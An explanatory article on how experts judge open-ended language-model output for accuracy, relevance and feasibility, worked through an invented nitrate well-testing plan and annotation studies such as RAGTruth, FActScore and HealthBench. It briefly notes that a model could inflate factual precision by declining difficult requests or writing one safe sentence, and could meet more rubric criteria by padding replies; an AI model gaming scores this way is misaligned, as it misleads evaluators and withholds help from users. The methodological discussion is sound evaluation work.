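# Expert review of open-ended AI output: checking accuracy, relevance and feasibility, and what it costs

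## What a reviewer of open-ended output has to decide

In expert review of AI output, a person who knows a subject reads and judges what a language model has written about it. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request. People now ask these programs for research summaries, treatment advice and work plans, and most of these requests have no answer key. Two good plans for the same job may not share a sentence, and a bad plan can read as smoothly as a good one.

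Open-ended output is text for a task that has many acceptable answers and no single key. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, contrasts open-ended tests with multiple-choice ones, in which the model selects from several given answers. The type of test largely determines whether a program can mark the answers.

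### Why a program can mark a letter and not a plan

A program can mark a multiple-choice question by comparing the letter the model returns with the answer key. The key may contain a mistake or the question may be ambiguous, but those are faults in the exam. Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out that two evaluators who use the same labels and scoring formula will calculate the same accuracy from the same answers. Some free-form answers are nearly as easy to mark, because a program can check whether a number falls within a tolerance or run code against tests.

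A model writes a 400-word plan as roughly 500 tokens, each a word or part of a word. If it can choose among 50,000 tokens at every step, the number of possible texts of that length has about 2,350 digits. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible plans to list in advance. Checking for a match with one good plan helps little. Raschka gives the example of a question about a state capital, where an exact-match program treats "Madison" and "The capital is Madison" as different answers. With a longer text, someone has to work out what it means, and it may deserve only part of the marks. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) gives these two reasons for ranking essays, proofs and short written answers as substantially harder to grade than multiple choice.

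Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen, in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI*, explain why the UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) relies more on open questions, with answers of 100 to 400 words, than on questions with fixed answers, even though open questions are harder to grade. A model can reach the right option in a multiple-choice question by ruling out the wrong ones, and open questions are closer to the way people use chatbots. AISI also holds that a model's knowledge of a field does not by itself show that it can give a scientist helpful instructions. The International Network warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards testing whatever a machine scores easily instead of what they set out to measure.

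The drawback of open questions is that they need a marker who understands the answer. According to *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), turning an existing exam into a test that a machine can run is mostly a solved problem for multiple choice but expensive for everything else. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it too costly and slow to have experts grade every response.

### An invented example: nitrate in twenty wells

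Suppose a county health officer in the rural United States asks a model for a plan to test 20 private wells for nitrate every month for a year on a budget of $5,000. The example is fictional, but a reviewer would check the plan against real limits, rules and prices.

Nitrate gets into well water from fertiliser, sewage and leaking septic tanks. It is most dangerous to babies. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's table of limits, *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations*, infants under six months who drink water with nitrate above the limit could become seriously ill and, without treatment, may die.

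The model's answer is about 400 words long and well organised, and it makes twelve claims that a reviewer can check. It also has these features:

- It gives the legal limit for nitrate as 44 milligrams per litre (mg/L) "as nitrogen".
- One paragraph covers the history of fertiliser. Nothing covers what to tell the households.
- The officer is to collect untreated water samples and store them for weeks before analysis.
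- The schedule needs 240 laboratory tests, at $25 each.

For this plan, an expert reviewer is someone with training or experience in drinking water, such as a laboratory chemist or an environmental health officer from another county. Even a careful crowdworker who is paid to read texts on any subject does not qualify.

The reviewer can mark the text in pieces of different sizes. A span is an unbroken run of tokens that the reviewer marks. For example, the reviewer can mark "44 mg/L as nitrogen" as false without marking the rest of the sentence. A claim is a statement that a reader can check by itself. One sentence may contain several claims, such as "Nitrate comes from fertiliser and septic tanks", which contains two. Claims this small are also called atomic facts.

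Other tools, such as rubrics, apply to the answer as a whole. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points. An answer might earn two points for giving the right limit in the right unit and three for telling households with high results what to do. Rubrics need careful wording. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen note that if the guidance requires at least two items out of five, the question has to ask for two, or the marker will penalise a good answer for not guessing the requirement. Rubrics can also be used for very long texts. *ExpertLongBench* (2025) has 11 tasks from nine fields, some with outputs of more than 5,000 tokens. Experts designed or validated the rubric for every task.

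In a pairwise comparison, the reviewer reads two outputs without knowing who or what wrote them and decides which is better. Raschka observes that this can be easier than giving an absolute score, but that the better output may still not be good enough to use. For example, if both well plans would spoil the samples, the reviewer would still choose one of them.

An LLM judge, or autograder, is a large language model (LLM) instructed to score or compare outputs. Its results are one of several kinds of automated metric, meaning a score that a computer produces without a human reading the output. Its verdict is a prediction about quality and can be wrong, like any other model output.

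### Is it true, does it do the task, would it work?

Whatever the tool, the reviewer of a plan has to decide whether its statements are true (accuracy), whether it does what the person asked for (relevance), and whether it would work if someone carried it out (feasibility). The well-water plan has problems with all three, for unrelated reasons.

The reviewer first checks accuracy. The EPA table puts the limit for nitrate at 10 mg/L "measured as Nitrogen", so it covers only the weight of the nitrogen in the nitrate. Nitrogen makes up 14 parts in 62 of nitrate by weight, so 10 mg/L as nitrogen equals 10 × 62/14, or about 44 mg/L as nitrate. The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry (ATSDR) gives the same two figures. The plan combines the number for nitrate with the unit for nitrogen, which makes its limit more than four times too high and would allow a well at 30 mg/L as nitrogen,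 three times the real limit, to pass.

A non-expert could easily accept this mistake, because a search for "44" and "nitrate" can turn up the figure on a government page. EPA's advice for parents, *Private Wells and Drinking Water Safety and Infants*, adds to the confusion by warning against more than 10 mg/L "of nitrate" without saying which convention applies. An expert might also object to the word "legal". The limit binds public water systems, but the federal government does not regulate private wells, as EPA's *Private Drinking Water Wells* explains. For these 20 households, 10 mg/L is therefore a benchmark, and exceeding it does not break federal law. The reviewer has to judge whether this makes the plan's claim more wrong or only loosely worded.

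Every line of the paragraph on fertiliser, by contrast, could be true, and the officer still could not use it. The officer needs to know what to say when a result comes back high. EPA's page for parents advises them not to mix the water with infant formula, to use bottled water, a public supply or tested water from a deeper well instead, and to ask the local health department for advice. Public water suppliers must notify consumers within 24 hours of learning of a violation, according to an EPA memorandum, *Use of Total Nitrate and Nitrite Analysis for Compliance Determinations* (Thompkins, 2020). The plan includes none of this, and a reviewer who looks only for false claims will miss the omission because there is no claim to check. To find it, the reviewer has to compare the answer with the request and with the purpose behind it, which the officer may not have stated.

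Feasibility depends on the samples and the money. Federal rules, as tabulated in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), allow 48 hours between collection and analysis for a nitrate sample kept at 4 °C, or 14 days if the water is chlorinated. They allow 28 days only if the sample is acidified with sulfuric acid and the laboratory measures nitrate and nitrite together. Thompkins gives the same periods. These rules cover official samples from public systems, but bacteria can alter the nitrate in a sample from a private well just as readily. If the samples had been stored for weeks without acid, the officer would have no good reason to trust the 240 results.

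The officer could not afford 240 tests in any case. Testing twenty wells monthly for a year at $25 a test would cost $6,000, which is $1,000 over the budget before transport and labour. The price is realistic, if low. ECCCHD's *Public Health Laboratory Testing Price* (2025), the price list of a local health department in Eau Claire, Wisconsin, lists a nitrate test at $25. The Wisconsin State Laboratory of Hygiene's *Public Environmental and Water Testing Prices* (2026) lists the same test at $35, which would bring the total to $8,400. The money would run out after ten months at the cheaper laboratory and after seven at the other. The schedule does need 240 tests and a test can cost $25, so a reviewer would find the error only by multiplying the two figures and comparing the result with the $5,000 budget.

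Fixing one fault in the plan leaves the others in place. With the right limit, its samples would still spoil. If the bottles reached the laboratory within two days and the schedule were cut to fit the budget, the plan would be workable, but the 44 mg/L figure would still make it dangerous. Raschka makes a similar point with summaries of a technical report that are supposed to have three bullet points. One is accurate but omits the report's main limitation, another covers every result but takes five bullets, and another is short and clear but misstates a number. A single right-or-wrong mark hides these differences. So does an average, because good marks for style and coverage can raise the score of a text whose central claim is false. The criteria can also conflict. For example, a note on the legal status of private wells would make the plan more accurate but longer.

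Experts seem to look beyond accuracy without being asked to. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) describes how ten specialists assessed a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. All of them checked its answers against the papers, paying particular attention to numbers, tables and mathematics. They also considered whether the system would be useful in their own work. This is limited evidence, since the group was small and answering questions about papers involves less planning than a year of water sampling.

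### Who commissions reviews, and what depends on them

Model developers commission expert judgement to find out whether a model has improved at professional work. For *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's 2026 test of life-science research tasks, a specialist in the field wrote each task and rubric, and each then went through several rounds of review. Developers can also use rubrics in training. A model drafts plans, a grader scores them against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring plans more likely, so a mistake in the rubric affects the model itself as well as its score.

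Safety evaluators want to know whether a model could help someone do serious harm. Their questions follow from a risk model, an account of who might misuse a system and how. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe a loop in which test results refine the risk models, government experts contribute to them, and evaluators report back to those experts. Evaluators often have to decide whether it is concerning that a model outperforms a group of human test-takers, and Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen advise them to agree on the criteria with the people who will use the results. Accuracy and feasibility both matter to this decision, because fluent instructions that fail in the laboratory are less dangerous than instructions that work. The International Network also considers businesses and governments, which depend on evaluators for evidence when they decide how to adopt AI.

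A hospital may have to decide whether to let a model draft advice to patients, and which drafts a clinician must see first. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) cites earlier work on validating AI in which expert review and clinical judgement are central to assessing safety. Its own list of jobs for experts includes writing reference answers, defining the topics a system must avoid, and ruling on borderline outputs. It is hard to give that last job to anyone else, because an answer can be medically correct and still be advice that the software should not give.

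Researchers also commission reviews, sometimes of documents that their own colleagues have to write. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) requires every grant applicant to submit a data management plan, which sets out how a project will store and share its data. Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans*, tested whether a model could do some of this work for researchers and librarians. They recruited 21 reviewers, many of them data librarians or research support staff, and gave each one three plans: an NIH sample and one from each of two models. The reviewers rated their satisfaction with each part of a plan and ticked the kinds of error they found. The form included separate boxes for incorrect or misleading information, missing content, failure to comply with the funder's policy, and choices the reviewer would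 not recommend. The last of these was the closest the form came to a check on whether the plan would work.

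## Checking factual accuracy word by word and claim by claim

The reviewers of the NIH data management plans could tick a box to record that a plan contained incorrect information, but the tick did not show which words were wrong or how much of the rest was sound. To find that out, a reviewer has to check the text in small pieces. The reviewer chooses the size of the pieces, decides what counts as evidence, labels each piece, records the type and severity of every error, and calculates a score. Each of these choices can change the score a lot, even when nobody disputes the facts.

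### Choosing the unit and the evidence

Suppose one sentence of the well-water plan reads: "The legal limit for nitrate is 44 mg/L as nitrogen, and infants are most at risk." A reviewer who labels whole sentences has to mark it false, although the part about infants is true. A reviewer who labels claims can mark the claim about the limit false and the one about infants true. A reviewer who labels spans highlights "44 mg/L as nitrogen". With token labels, each word or part of a word gets its own yes or no.

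The error rate also depends on the unit, so a developer could truthfully report very different figures for the same text by counting answers or words. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 17,790 answers from six language models and paid annotators to mark the words that the models' source material did not support. About 43% of the answers contain at least one marked span. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) turned the same marks into labels on single words and found that they cover only 5.6% of the text.

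The reviewer also needs to decide what evidence to check the output against before labelling anything. RAGTruth covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds documents and passes them to the model along with the request. The models answered everyday questions from three retrieved passages, described a restaurant or bar from a database record and customer reviews, or summarised a news article. Annotators compared each response only with the material the model had received.

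The well-water plan comes with no such packet of documents, so its reviewer has to know to check the limit against the EPA table, the storage times against federal rules, and the cost against a laboratory's price list.

### Marking spans

SCARECROW is an early scheme for marking problems in open-ended text. It dates from 2021, when crowdworkers could no longer reliably tell the output of OpenAI's GPT-3 from human writing. In *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021) trained crowdworkers to select the smallest stretch of text that contained a problem, classify the problem as one of ten types, grade its severity and explain what was wrong. The researchers wanted small spans because an analyst can widen a span later but cannot narrow it. The workers marked more than 41,000 spans in about 1,300 paragraphs of news text, some written by models and some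 by people.

Five of the ten types concern language, such as repetition or self-contradiction. Three concern facts: bad arithmetic, violations of common sense, and statements the annotator knows are wrong. The other two, "Needs Google" and "Technical Jargon", mark passages the annotator cannot judge without help. A crowdworker would probably give "44 mg/L as nitrogen" one of these labels, since it looks wrong only to someone who knows the two ways of stating the limit. Neither label is evidence of an error, and workers used both most often on human-written paragraphs.

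RAGTruth sorts problem spans into four types, based on whether the span contradicts the source or adds something the source does not contain, and whether the problem is evident or subtle. A wrong number is an evident conflict, while a word that makes an event sound more serious than the source does is a subtle one. Annotators found many more additions than contradictions. Additions can take longer to check, because a reviewer can often settle a contradiction by finding one sentence but has to search all the source material to be sure that it does not contain a detail.

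Two annotators marked each RAGTruth answer independently, and a third person reviewed it if their marks differed considerably. The two agreed 91.8% of the time on the answer as a whole but only 78.8% of the time at the span level. The annotators had degrees in English, communications or similar fields, which suits the task of comparing two texts. The figures are weak evidence of how a chemist and a health officer would do with the well-water plan.

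Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 3*, applied the idea to 14 languages with the Mu-SHROOM dataset. They wrote factual questions from Wikipedia pages, generated answers with 38 models, and gave each chosen answer to at least three annotators. The annotators highlighted the fewest characters they would need to change or delete to make the answer correct. They could consult other Wikipedia articles but no other source. The organisers picked answers that seemed to contain mistakes, so Mu-SHROOM can be used to test whether a person or program can find errors, but not to estimate how often models make them.

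Mu-SHROOM keeps two versions of the result. One counts a character as false if more than half of the annotators marked it. The other records the share of annotators who marked each character, which distinguishes a two-to-one split from full agreement.

### From spans to token labels

Developers who train programs to flag false words usually need a label for every token, so someone has to convert the marked spans into token labels. Itkin's rule is to label a word false if more than 50% of its characters fall inside a marked span. For example, "nitrogen" is labeled false if the mark covers "nitro", but not if it covers only "nit".

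Applying this conversion to all 17,790 RAGTruth answers, about 2.3 million tokens, gave 13,277 unbroken runs of false tokens with a median length of five. Niu and colleagues report 14,289 spans in the same data. Itkin does not explain the difference, but the conversion would merge spans that touch and drop any that cover less than half a word. The median also depends on the counting method. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (Snel and Oh, 2025) reports medians of six to eight tokens for four of the six models, leaving out the two from OpenAI. It counts the tokens that the models themselves produce, which are often shorter than words.

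The runs of false tokens vary widely in length, which strongly affects any score that counts tokens. In Itkin's figures, 10.5% of the runs are one token long and 9.2% are longer than 20. Since the average run has 9.4 tokens, the one-token errors make up only about 1% of all the false tokens, while the runs longer than 20 make up at least a fifth. A program could lose almost nothing on a token-level score while missing every one-word error in the dataset, the same kind of error as the one in the well-water plan.

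### Where an error begins and ends

It is often unclear which words a reviewer should mark. Under the Mu-SHROOM rule, a reviewer would mark "44" in "44 mg/L as nitrogen", because the shortest correction is to change it to "10". An expert might instead mark "nitrogen", because 44 is a valid figure for the limit as nitrate. A third reviewer might mark the whole phrase, because the number and the unit are wrong only in combination.

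All three reviewers have found the same error, but their agreement would score low on intersection over union, a common measure of overlap. For two reviewers, it divides the number of characters both marked by the number at least one of them marked. The score is 0 for "44" and "nitrogen", and 2/19, or 0.11, for "44" and the whole 19-character phrase.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same habit in *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*. Some annotators highlight only the main noun for an error that others mark as a full noun phrase or a sentence. In one Chinese answer from Mu-SHROOM, the final labels cover two of the three characters in the word for "producer". Liu and colleagues do not count how often such differences occur. If they are common, they would help explain why RAGTruth's annotators agreed less on spans than on whole answers, although some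 of that gap must come from errors that one annotator missed.

An example from Niu and colleagues shows how marking too many words can distort a token-level score. The source passage recommends 3D ultrasounds between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gives 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". The annotator marked the 11 words from "between" to "pictures", though changing two numbers would fix the sentence. A second reviewer who marked only those two numbers would get 31% on F1, the usual combined score, because the marks would all fall inside the annotator's span but cover only 2 of its 11 words. A reviewer who marked the same 11 words as the annotator would get 100% without having located the error any better.

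Agreement figures need similar care. Vázquez and colleagues measure agreement as the average share of annotators who marked each character. They count only characters that at least one annotator marked, so three annotators who marked entirely different characters would still score 0.33. Scores range from 0.49 for the English test set to 0.87 for the Italian one. Adding annotators also lowers the score, and English had more of them than most languages. When Vázquez and colleagues drew smaller groups of annotators at random, they found that group size explained only part of the low English score.

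Liu and colleagues instead asked 40 people to correct the 150 Chinese test answers from Mu-SHROOM in a word processor that recorded every change, and treated deleted text as false. Four people corrected each answer. Their agreement, measured as the share of pairs who treated a token alike, averaged 0.756, against 0.462 for the original highlighting. People may well read more carefully when they have to produce a correct sentence than when they only highlight. But the rewriters were different people and could use Google or GPT-4o, while the original annotators had only Wikipedia, so the higher agreement may not be due to the method alone.

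Rewriting also means that a true statement can count as an error. One answer in the study named *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* as David Sandberg's first film and added that it had won the top prize at Cannes. The rewriter corrected the film to *Lights Out* and deleted the sentence about the prize, which was true of *Sex, Lies, and Videotape* but didn't belong in the corrected answer. A reviewer who marks only false statements might leave that sentence in.

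### Splitting the text into claims

Checking claims avoids most arguments about boundaries, because the reviewer judges a statement and not a stretch of text. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, asked three AI systems for short biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. The procedure then had two stages:

1. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts. To save time, they started from a draft by InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, and corrected it.
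2. Other annotators gave every fact one of three labels. If it had nothing to do with the request, they chose "Irrelevant" and did not check it. Otherwise they searched the English Wikipedia and chose "Supported" or "Not-supported".

Two people labelled the same facts for a tenth of the data. They agreed on 96% of labels for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity, which searches the web before answering. Agreement was high, but Min and colleagues had chosen biographies because they consist of specific facts that leave little room for debate, and had named a single source as the authority. The annotators were freelancers who needed no special knowledge of the people described.

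The study shows why a sentence is too large a unit for checking accuracy. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of them mixed supported and unsupported facts. A model can get a person's profession right but a career detail wrong. One biography said the baseball player Eric Hacker was the International League's Pitcher of the Year, but according to Wikipedia he was Pitcher of the Week. Errors were also more frequent for obscure people and towards the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suggest that the facts that usually come first, such as nationality, appear more often in training data, and that an early mistake leads to later ones.

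Evaluators who checked whole sentences had handled partly supported ones in two ways. Some added a label for partial support, but people disagree about what it covers. Others accepted a sentence only if everything in it was supported, which treats a sentence with one error the same as a sentence with nothing right.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce mistakes. Rykov, Ionov and colleagues (2026), in *ENOKI*, warn that if the split drops a condition or a qualifier, the reviewer checks a statement that the model never made. For example, someone might divide the well-water plan's false claim into "The limit for nitrate is 44 mg/L" and "The limit is measured as nitrogen". ATSDR's figures support the first statement, if the reader takes it to mean nitrate by weight, and the EPA table supports the second. The plan would then have 13 claims, all supported, and the reviewer would miss the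 dangerous error.

To link a false claim to its place in the text, Rykov and colleagues build it up as a series of complete claims, each more detailed than the last. If the evidence shows that a mushroom is cultivated in China but the answer gives northern China, the reviewer first checks "cultivated in China", which passes, and then "cultivated in northern China", which fails, so "northern" is the word to mark. Marking is still not easy. Two people who marked 100 long answers by hand agreed on about 80% of characters, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.58, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

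The "Irrelevant" label covers facts that depend on an earlier false one, like the prize for the wrong film, as well as material that has nothing to do with the person. Min and colleagues count such facts in the total, which lowers the score and means it reflects relevance as well as accuracy. Perplexity, which often copied irrelevant search results, scored 71.5% and ChatGPT 58.3%. Excluding the irrelevant facts, the scores calculated from the published label shares are about 85% and 65%.

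Min and colleagues also built an automated version of the procedure. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) used openly available models to reproduce that version's ranking of ten models.

### Supported is not the same as true

A "Supported" label means that the chosen evidence backs the claim. The claim may still be false, and a claim without the label may be true.

In RAGTruth, a model might write that a restaurant takes credit cards when the record does not mention payment. Annotators marked such statements even though they may well be true. Niu and colleagues did this because, they argue, models often get such details wrong when they rely on memory, and developers of these systems usually tell the model to stay within the documents. They gave statements that might be true an extra tag so that other researchers can count them differently.

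Min and colleagues looked more closely at 30 of Perplexity's unsupported facts. A sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from the pages where a reader would expect them, such as a film role that neither the actor's page nor the film's page mentioned. Three were annotators' mistakes. In one, Wikipedia confirmed that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*, but on the newspaper's page rather than his own. Missing evidence is a much weaker reason to call a claim false than a contradiction is, and using one label for both hides this difference.

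A claim can also be supported by its source and still mislead. A plan that copied the ambiguous limit of 10 mg/L "of nitrate" from EPA's page for parents would pass a check against that page. But if the laboratory reported its results as nitrate by weight, the officer would start rejecting wells at about 2.3 mg/L as nitrogen, less than a quarter of the federal limit. The mistake wouldn't harm any babies, but families would buy bottled water they didn't need.

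The presence of a citation is also a poor guide to whether a sentence is supported. In Perplexity's biographies, 36.0% of the supported sentences had citations, as did 37.6% of the unsupported ones. A reviewer has to open the cited page to see whether it contains the claim, and know the subject to judge whether it is the right page to rely on.

### Scoring the well-water plan

Factual precision is the share of claims that are supported. The well-water plan makes twelve claims and eleven have support, so its precision is 92%. Even with that score, an officer who followed the plan could pass wells at more than four times the real limit.

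The figure also depends on reviewer decisions unrelated to the quality of the plan. If the reviewer split each of the eleven correct claims in two, precision would rise to 22/23, or 96%. The instruction to store untreated samples for weeks is not counted, because an instruction is neither true nor false. If the reviewer restated it as the claim "untreated samples keep for weeks", precision would fall to 11/13, or 85%.

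The formula treats all claims as equally important, which Min and colleagues list as one of its assumptions. Translation evaluators have long used a scheme that weights errors by severity, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). A professional translator marks the span of each error in a translation, assigns it a category such as accuracy, terminology or fluency, and grades it as minor, major or critical. A common set of weights is 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. The evaluator adds up the points and adjusts for the length of the text.

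These weights can reverse the ranking of two plans. A rival plan might state the right limit but make five trivial mistakes in its twelve claims, such as a slightly outdated price. Its precision would be only 7/12, or 58%, far worse than the original's, but its MQM penalty would be 5 points, compared with 25 for the original.

A reviewer who prefers a percentage can weight the claims instead. The score is then the total weight of the supported claims divided by the total weight of all claims. The table shows the result for the original plan if each of the eleven correct claims has a weight of 1.

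| Weight of the claim about the limit | Calculation | Weighted precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 11/12 | 92% |
| 5 (major) | 11/16 | 69% |
| 25 (critical) | 11/36 | 31% |

The reviewer should weight each claim by the harm a mistake in it would do, and should set the weights before checking the claims. A plan with the correct limit and one trivial mistake then scores 35/36, or 97%. If the reviewer instead gives extra weight only to serious errors after finding them, the plan gets no extra credit for getting the important claims right, and it scores 11/12, or 92%.

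The score now depends on the weight given to the error, and choosing that weight takes expertise. A reader who took the wrong unit for a typing error would call it minor and arrive back at 92%. The definition of severity also matters. SCARECROW's three levels measure how hard a passage is to understand, and the sentence about the limit is clear, so it would probably get the mildest grade. Even 31% is an odd way to express the result for a plan that could make a baby ill, because the officer should not use any of it until someone has corrected the limit. Reporting critical errors separately, without averaging them with anything, would be more useful.

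### What each unit costs and hides

SCARECROW's crowdworkers took a median of about three and a half minutes to check a paragraph of 80 to 145 tokens. At that pace, one reading of the 500-token well-water plan would take between 12 and 22 minutes, not counting time to look things up. Liu and colleagues' participants, who did look things up, spent about an hour on 15 answers.

Claim checking is slower because the reviewer needs evidence for each statement, including the correct ones. The biographies in Min and colleagues' study averaged only about 110 to 155 words but contained 26 to 41 facts. The well-water plan is much longer but has only twelve claims, mainly because plans are mostly instructions.

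| Unit | Effort | What it hides | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | Lowest: one verdict per sentence | Which part of a mixed sentence is false | Quick screening, to decide which texts need a closer look |
| Claim | Highest: split the text, then find evidence for every statement | Where the error is in the text, and errors that a careless split removes | Comparing models, or checking a text that someone will act on |
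| Span | Moderate: one careful reading with the evidence at hand | How many statements the reviewer checked and found correct | Sending a draft back for correction |
| Token | Little beyond the spans, if a program converts them | Which statement is false and why, and how serious it is | Training or testing programs that flag words |

For the well-water plan, it is probably best to check all twelve claims and then highlight the wrong words in the one that fails. The officer needs to know that someone has verified the other eleven, which the highlight alone does not show, and needs to see exactly what to change.

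### What precision leaves out

An omission, such as the missing advice to households in the well-water plan, does not affect precision. Min and colleagues give the example of an almost entirely correct biography of Mary I of England. It explains that her father's annulment put her status in doubt and that she lost her place in the succession, but never mentions how she regained it and became queen.

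Irrelevant content can raise precision. Suppose four of the twelve claims in the well-water plan, all of them correct, come from the paragraph on the history of fertiliser. Deleting that paragraph would improve the plan but lower its precision from 92% (11/12) to 88% (7/8). A model could also reach 100% by writing a single safe sentence, or raise its average by declining difficult requests. ChatGPT declined about 14% of the biography requests, and the score excludes them.

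Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often the model declined to answer and how many facts it gave, alongside precision. In a larger test with their automated version, GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, but GPT-4's biographies contained 61 facts on average and ChatGPT's 37. A count of facts still does not measure recall, which is the share of the facts the reader needed that appear in the answer. To calculate recall, a reviewer needs a list of those facts, and the health officer's request did not include one.

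## Judging whether an answer does the task

The health officer specified the wells, the schedule and the budget, but didn't mention the conversations with families that will follow a high result. Someone asking for a testing plan may not have thought about those conversations, but a reviewer who has run a sampling programme probably has.

### Four ways to miss the point

An accurate answer can still fail the person who asked for it:

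- It may break an instruction. The well-water plan covers 20 wells every month, as requested, but costs more than $5,000.
- It may leave out something important, such as what households should do about a high result.
- It may include material that the reader has no use for, such as the history of fertiliser.
- It may not fit the reader's situation. A plan that told the officer to follow the 24-hour notification rule would apply a duty of public water suppliers to private wells.

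Omissions and poor fit are harder to spot than mistakes in counting wells or adding up costs, which any careful reader can check. People with different backgrounds also look for different things. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for judging a model's answers. They also had five language models write criteria for the same tasks. The experts concentrated on facts and on preventing misconceptions, while the lay users cared more about whether an answer was usable and well presented. The models produced low-level checks tied to the immediate request.

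The study is qualitative and covers only two fields, but it suggests that a chemist should not be the only judge of the well-water plan. The officer, or someone in a similar job, can better judge whether a small county office could follow the plan.

### Rating scales, rubrics and blind comparisons

A rating scale is the quickest way to record a judgement. The reviewer reads the plan and gives it, say, 3 out of 5 for usefulness. The scale doesn't have to be adapted to each task, so an organisation can use the same form for water plans and legal briefs. But a developer cannot tell from a 3 what to fix, and one reviewer's 3 may be another's 4. *ExpertLongBench* criticises an earlier test for relying on experts' ratings of usefulness, on the grounds that they are subjective and coarse.

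Ratings can also bunch together. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts rate the overall quality of 220 tasks from 1 to 5. The average was 4.47, and half of the tasks scored between 4.3 and 4.7. The tasks had been through several rounds of revision, so high ratings are unsurprising, but the scale left little room to tell a good task from an excellent one.

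A rubric written for the task takes much longer to prepare, but it lets the reviewer answer narrow questions, such as whether the plan tells households what to do, and anyone can see where the plan lost points. If the author finishes the rubric before reading any answers, the reviewer is also less likely to be impressed by fluent but empty text.

A blind pairwise comparison does not require anyone to define a good answer in advance, so the reviewer can give credit for a clear structure or for an idea that no rubric author thought of. It also has no maximum score. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that evaluators could keep measuring progress by replacing the human work in their test with output from increasingly strong models. However, the method needs a second answer worth comparing with, and a preference alone does not show why the reviewer chose an answer, so evaluators have to ask reviewers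 to explain their choices.

### Scoring the well-water plan with a rubric

A rubric can account for omissions by giving points for what an answer should contain, and it can deduct points for irrelevant material. The table shows how a short rubric like this would work on the well-water plan.

| Criterion | Points | Does it apply to the plan? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers all 20 wells every month for a year | +2 | Yes | 2 |
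| States the cost of each test | +1 | Yes | 1 |
| Warns that infants are most at risk | +2 | Yes | 2 |
| Keeps the cost of testing within $5,000 | +2 | No | 0 |
| Gives the limit as 10 mg/L as nitrogen | +2 | No | 0 |
| Tells households with high results what to do | +3 | No | 0 |
| Spends a paragraph on background the officer did not ask for | −1 | Yes | −1 |

The plan earns 5 points and loses 1, for a total of 4. The maximum is 12, for an answer that meets every positive criterion and avoids the negative one. The plan scores 4/12, or 33%.

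Deleting the fertiliser paragraph would raise the score to 5/12 (42%), but it would also lower the plan's factual precision. Adding the advice to households as well would add three more points, for a score of 8/12 (67%). An answer that earned no points but included the unwanted paragraph would score −1/12 (−8%), unless the evaluator counted negative totals as zero.

If the penalty for the fertiliser paragraph were 3 instead of 1, the original plan would score 2/12, or 17%. The rubric's author also has to describe unwanted material in general terms, because nobody can list every irrelevant subject in advance. The reviewer therefore has to decide what counts as background.

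### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria

OpenAI used this kind of scoring for HealthBench, its 2025 test of how well models respond to health questions. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a newer Chinese test, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 rubric criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

In HealthBench, the model under test writes a reply to the last message in a conversation. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) reports that some criteria require the reply to include specific facts, while others concern whether it suits the reader, such as by avoiding technical jargon. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) also lists following instructions and telling the user when to seek further care. Each criterion carries positive or negative points. The score is the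 total points for the criteria that the reply meets, divided by the maximum possible.

The physicians set the standard, and a language model, GPT-4.1, grades the answers against it. HealthBench includes a meta-evaluation to check a model grader, in which researchers compare its judgments on individual criteria with physicians' judgments. UK Government BEIS's *HealthBench*, the guide to a public version of the test, lists the meta-evaluation as a separate task, so other researchers can run it.

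Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Fierce Healthcare (*OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*) that grading each response against physician-written criteria was "a very good way" to evaluate models. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical test, objects that HealthBench's physicians set the points by hand without a transparent reason for ranking one element above another. It generates its own criteria automatically from clinical guidelines, which makes each criterion easier to trace to evidence. However, a guideline is unlikely to cover everything a particular person needs from a reply.

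By April 2026 OpenAI had published a successor, HealthBench Professional, with 525 cases based on clinicians' conversations with models. At least three physicians reviewed each case over three phases, according to OpenMFM's *HealthBench Professional* (2026). The new test also adjusts scores for reply length. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that length can influence automated evaluations. A model that lists everything it can about a condition has more chances to meet positive criteria, and a rubric may contain few penalties for padding.

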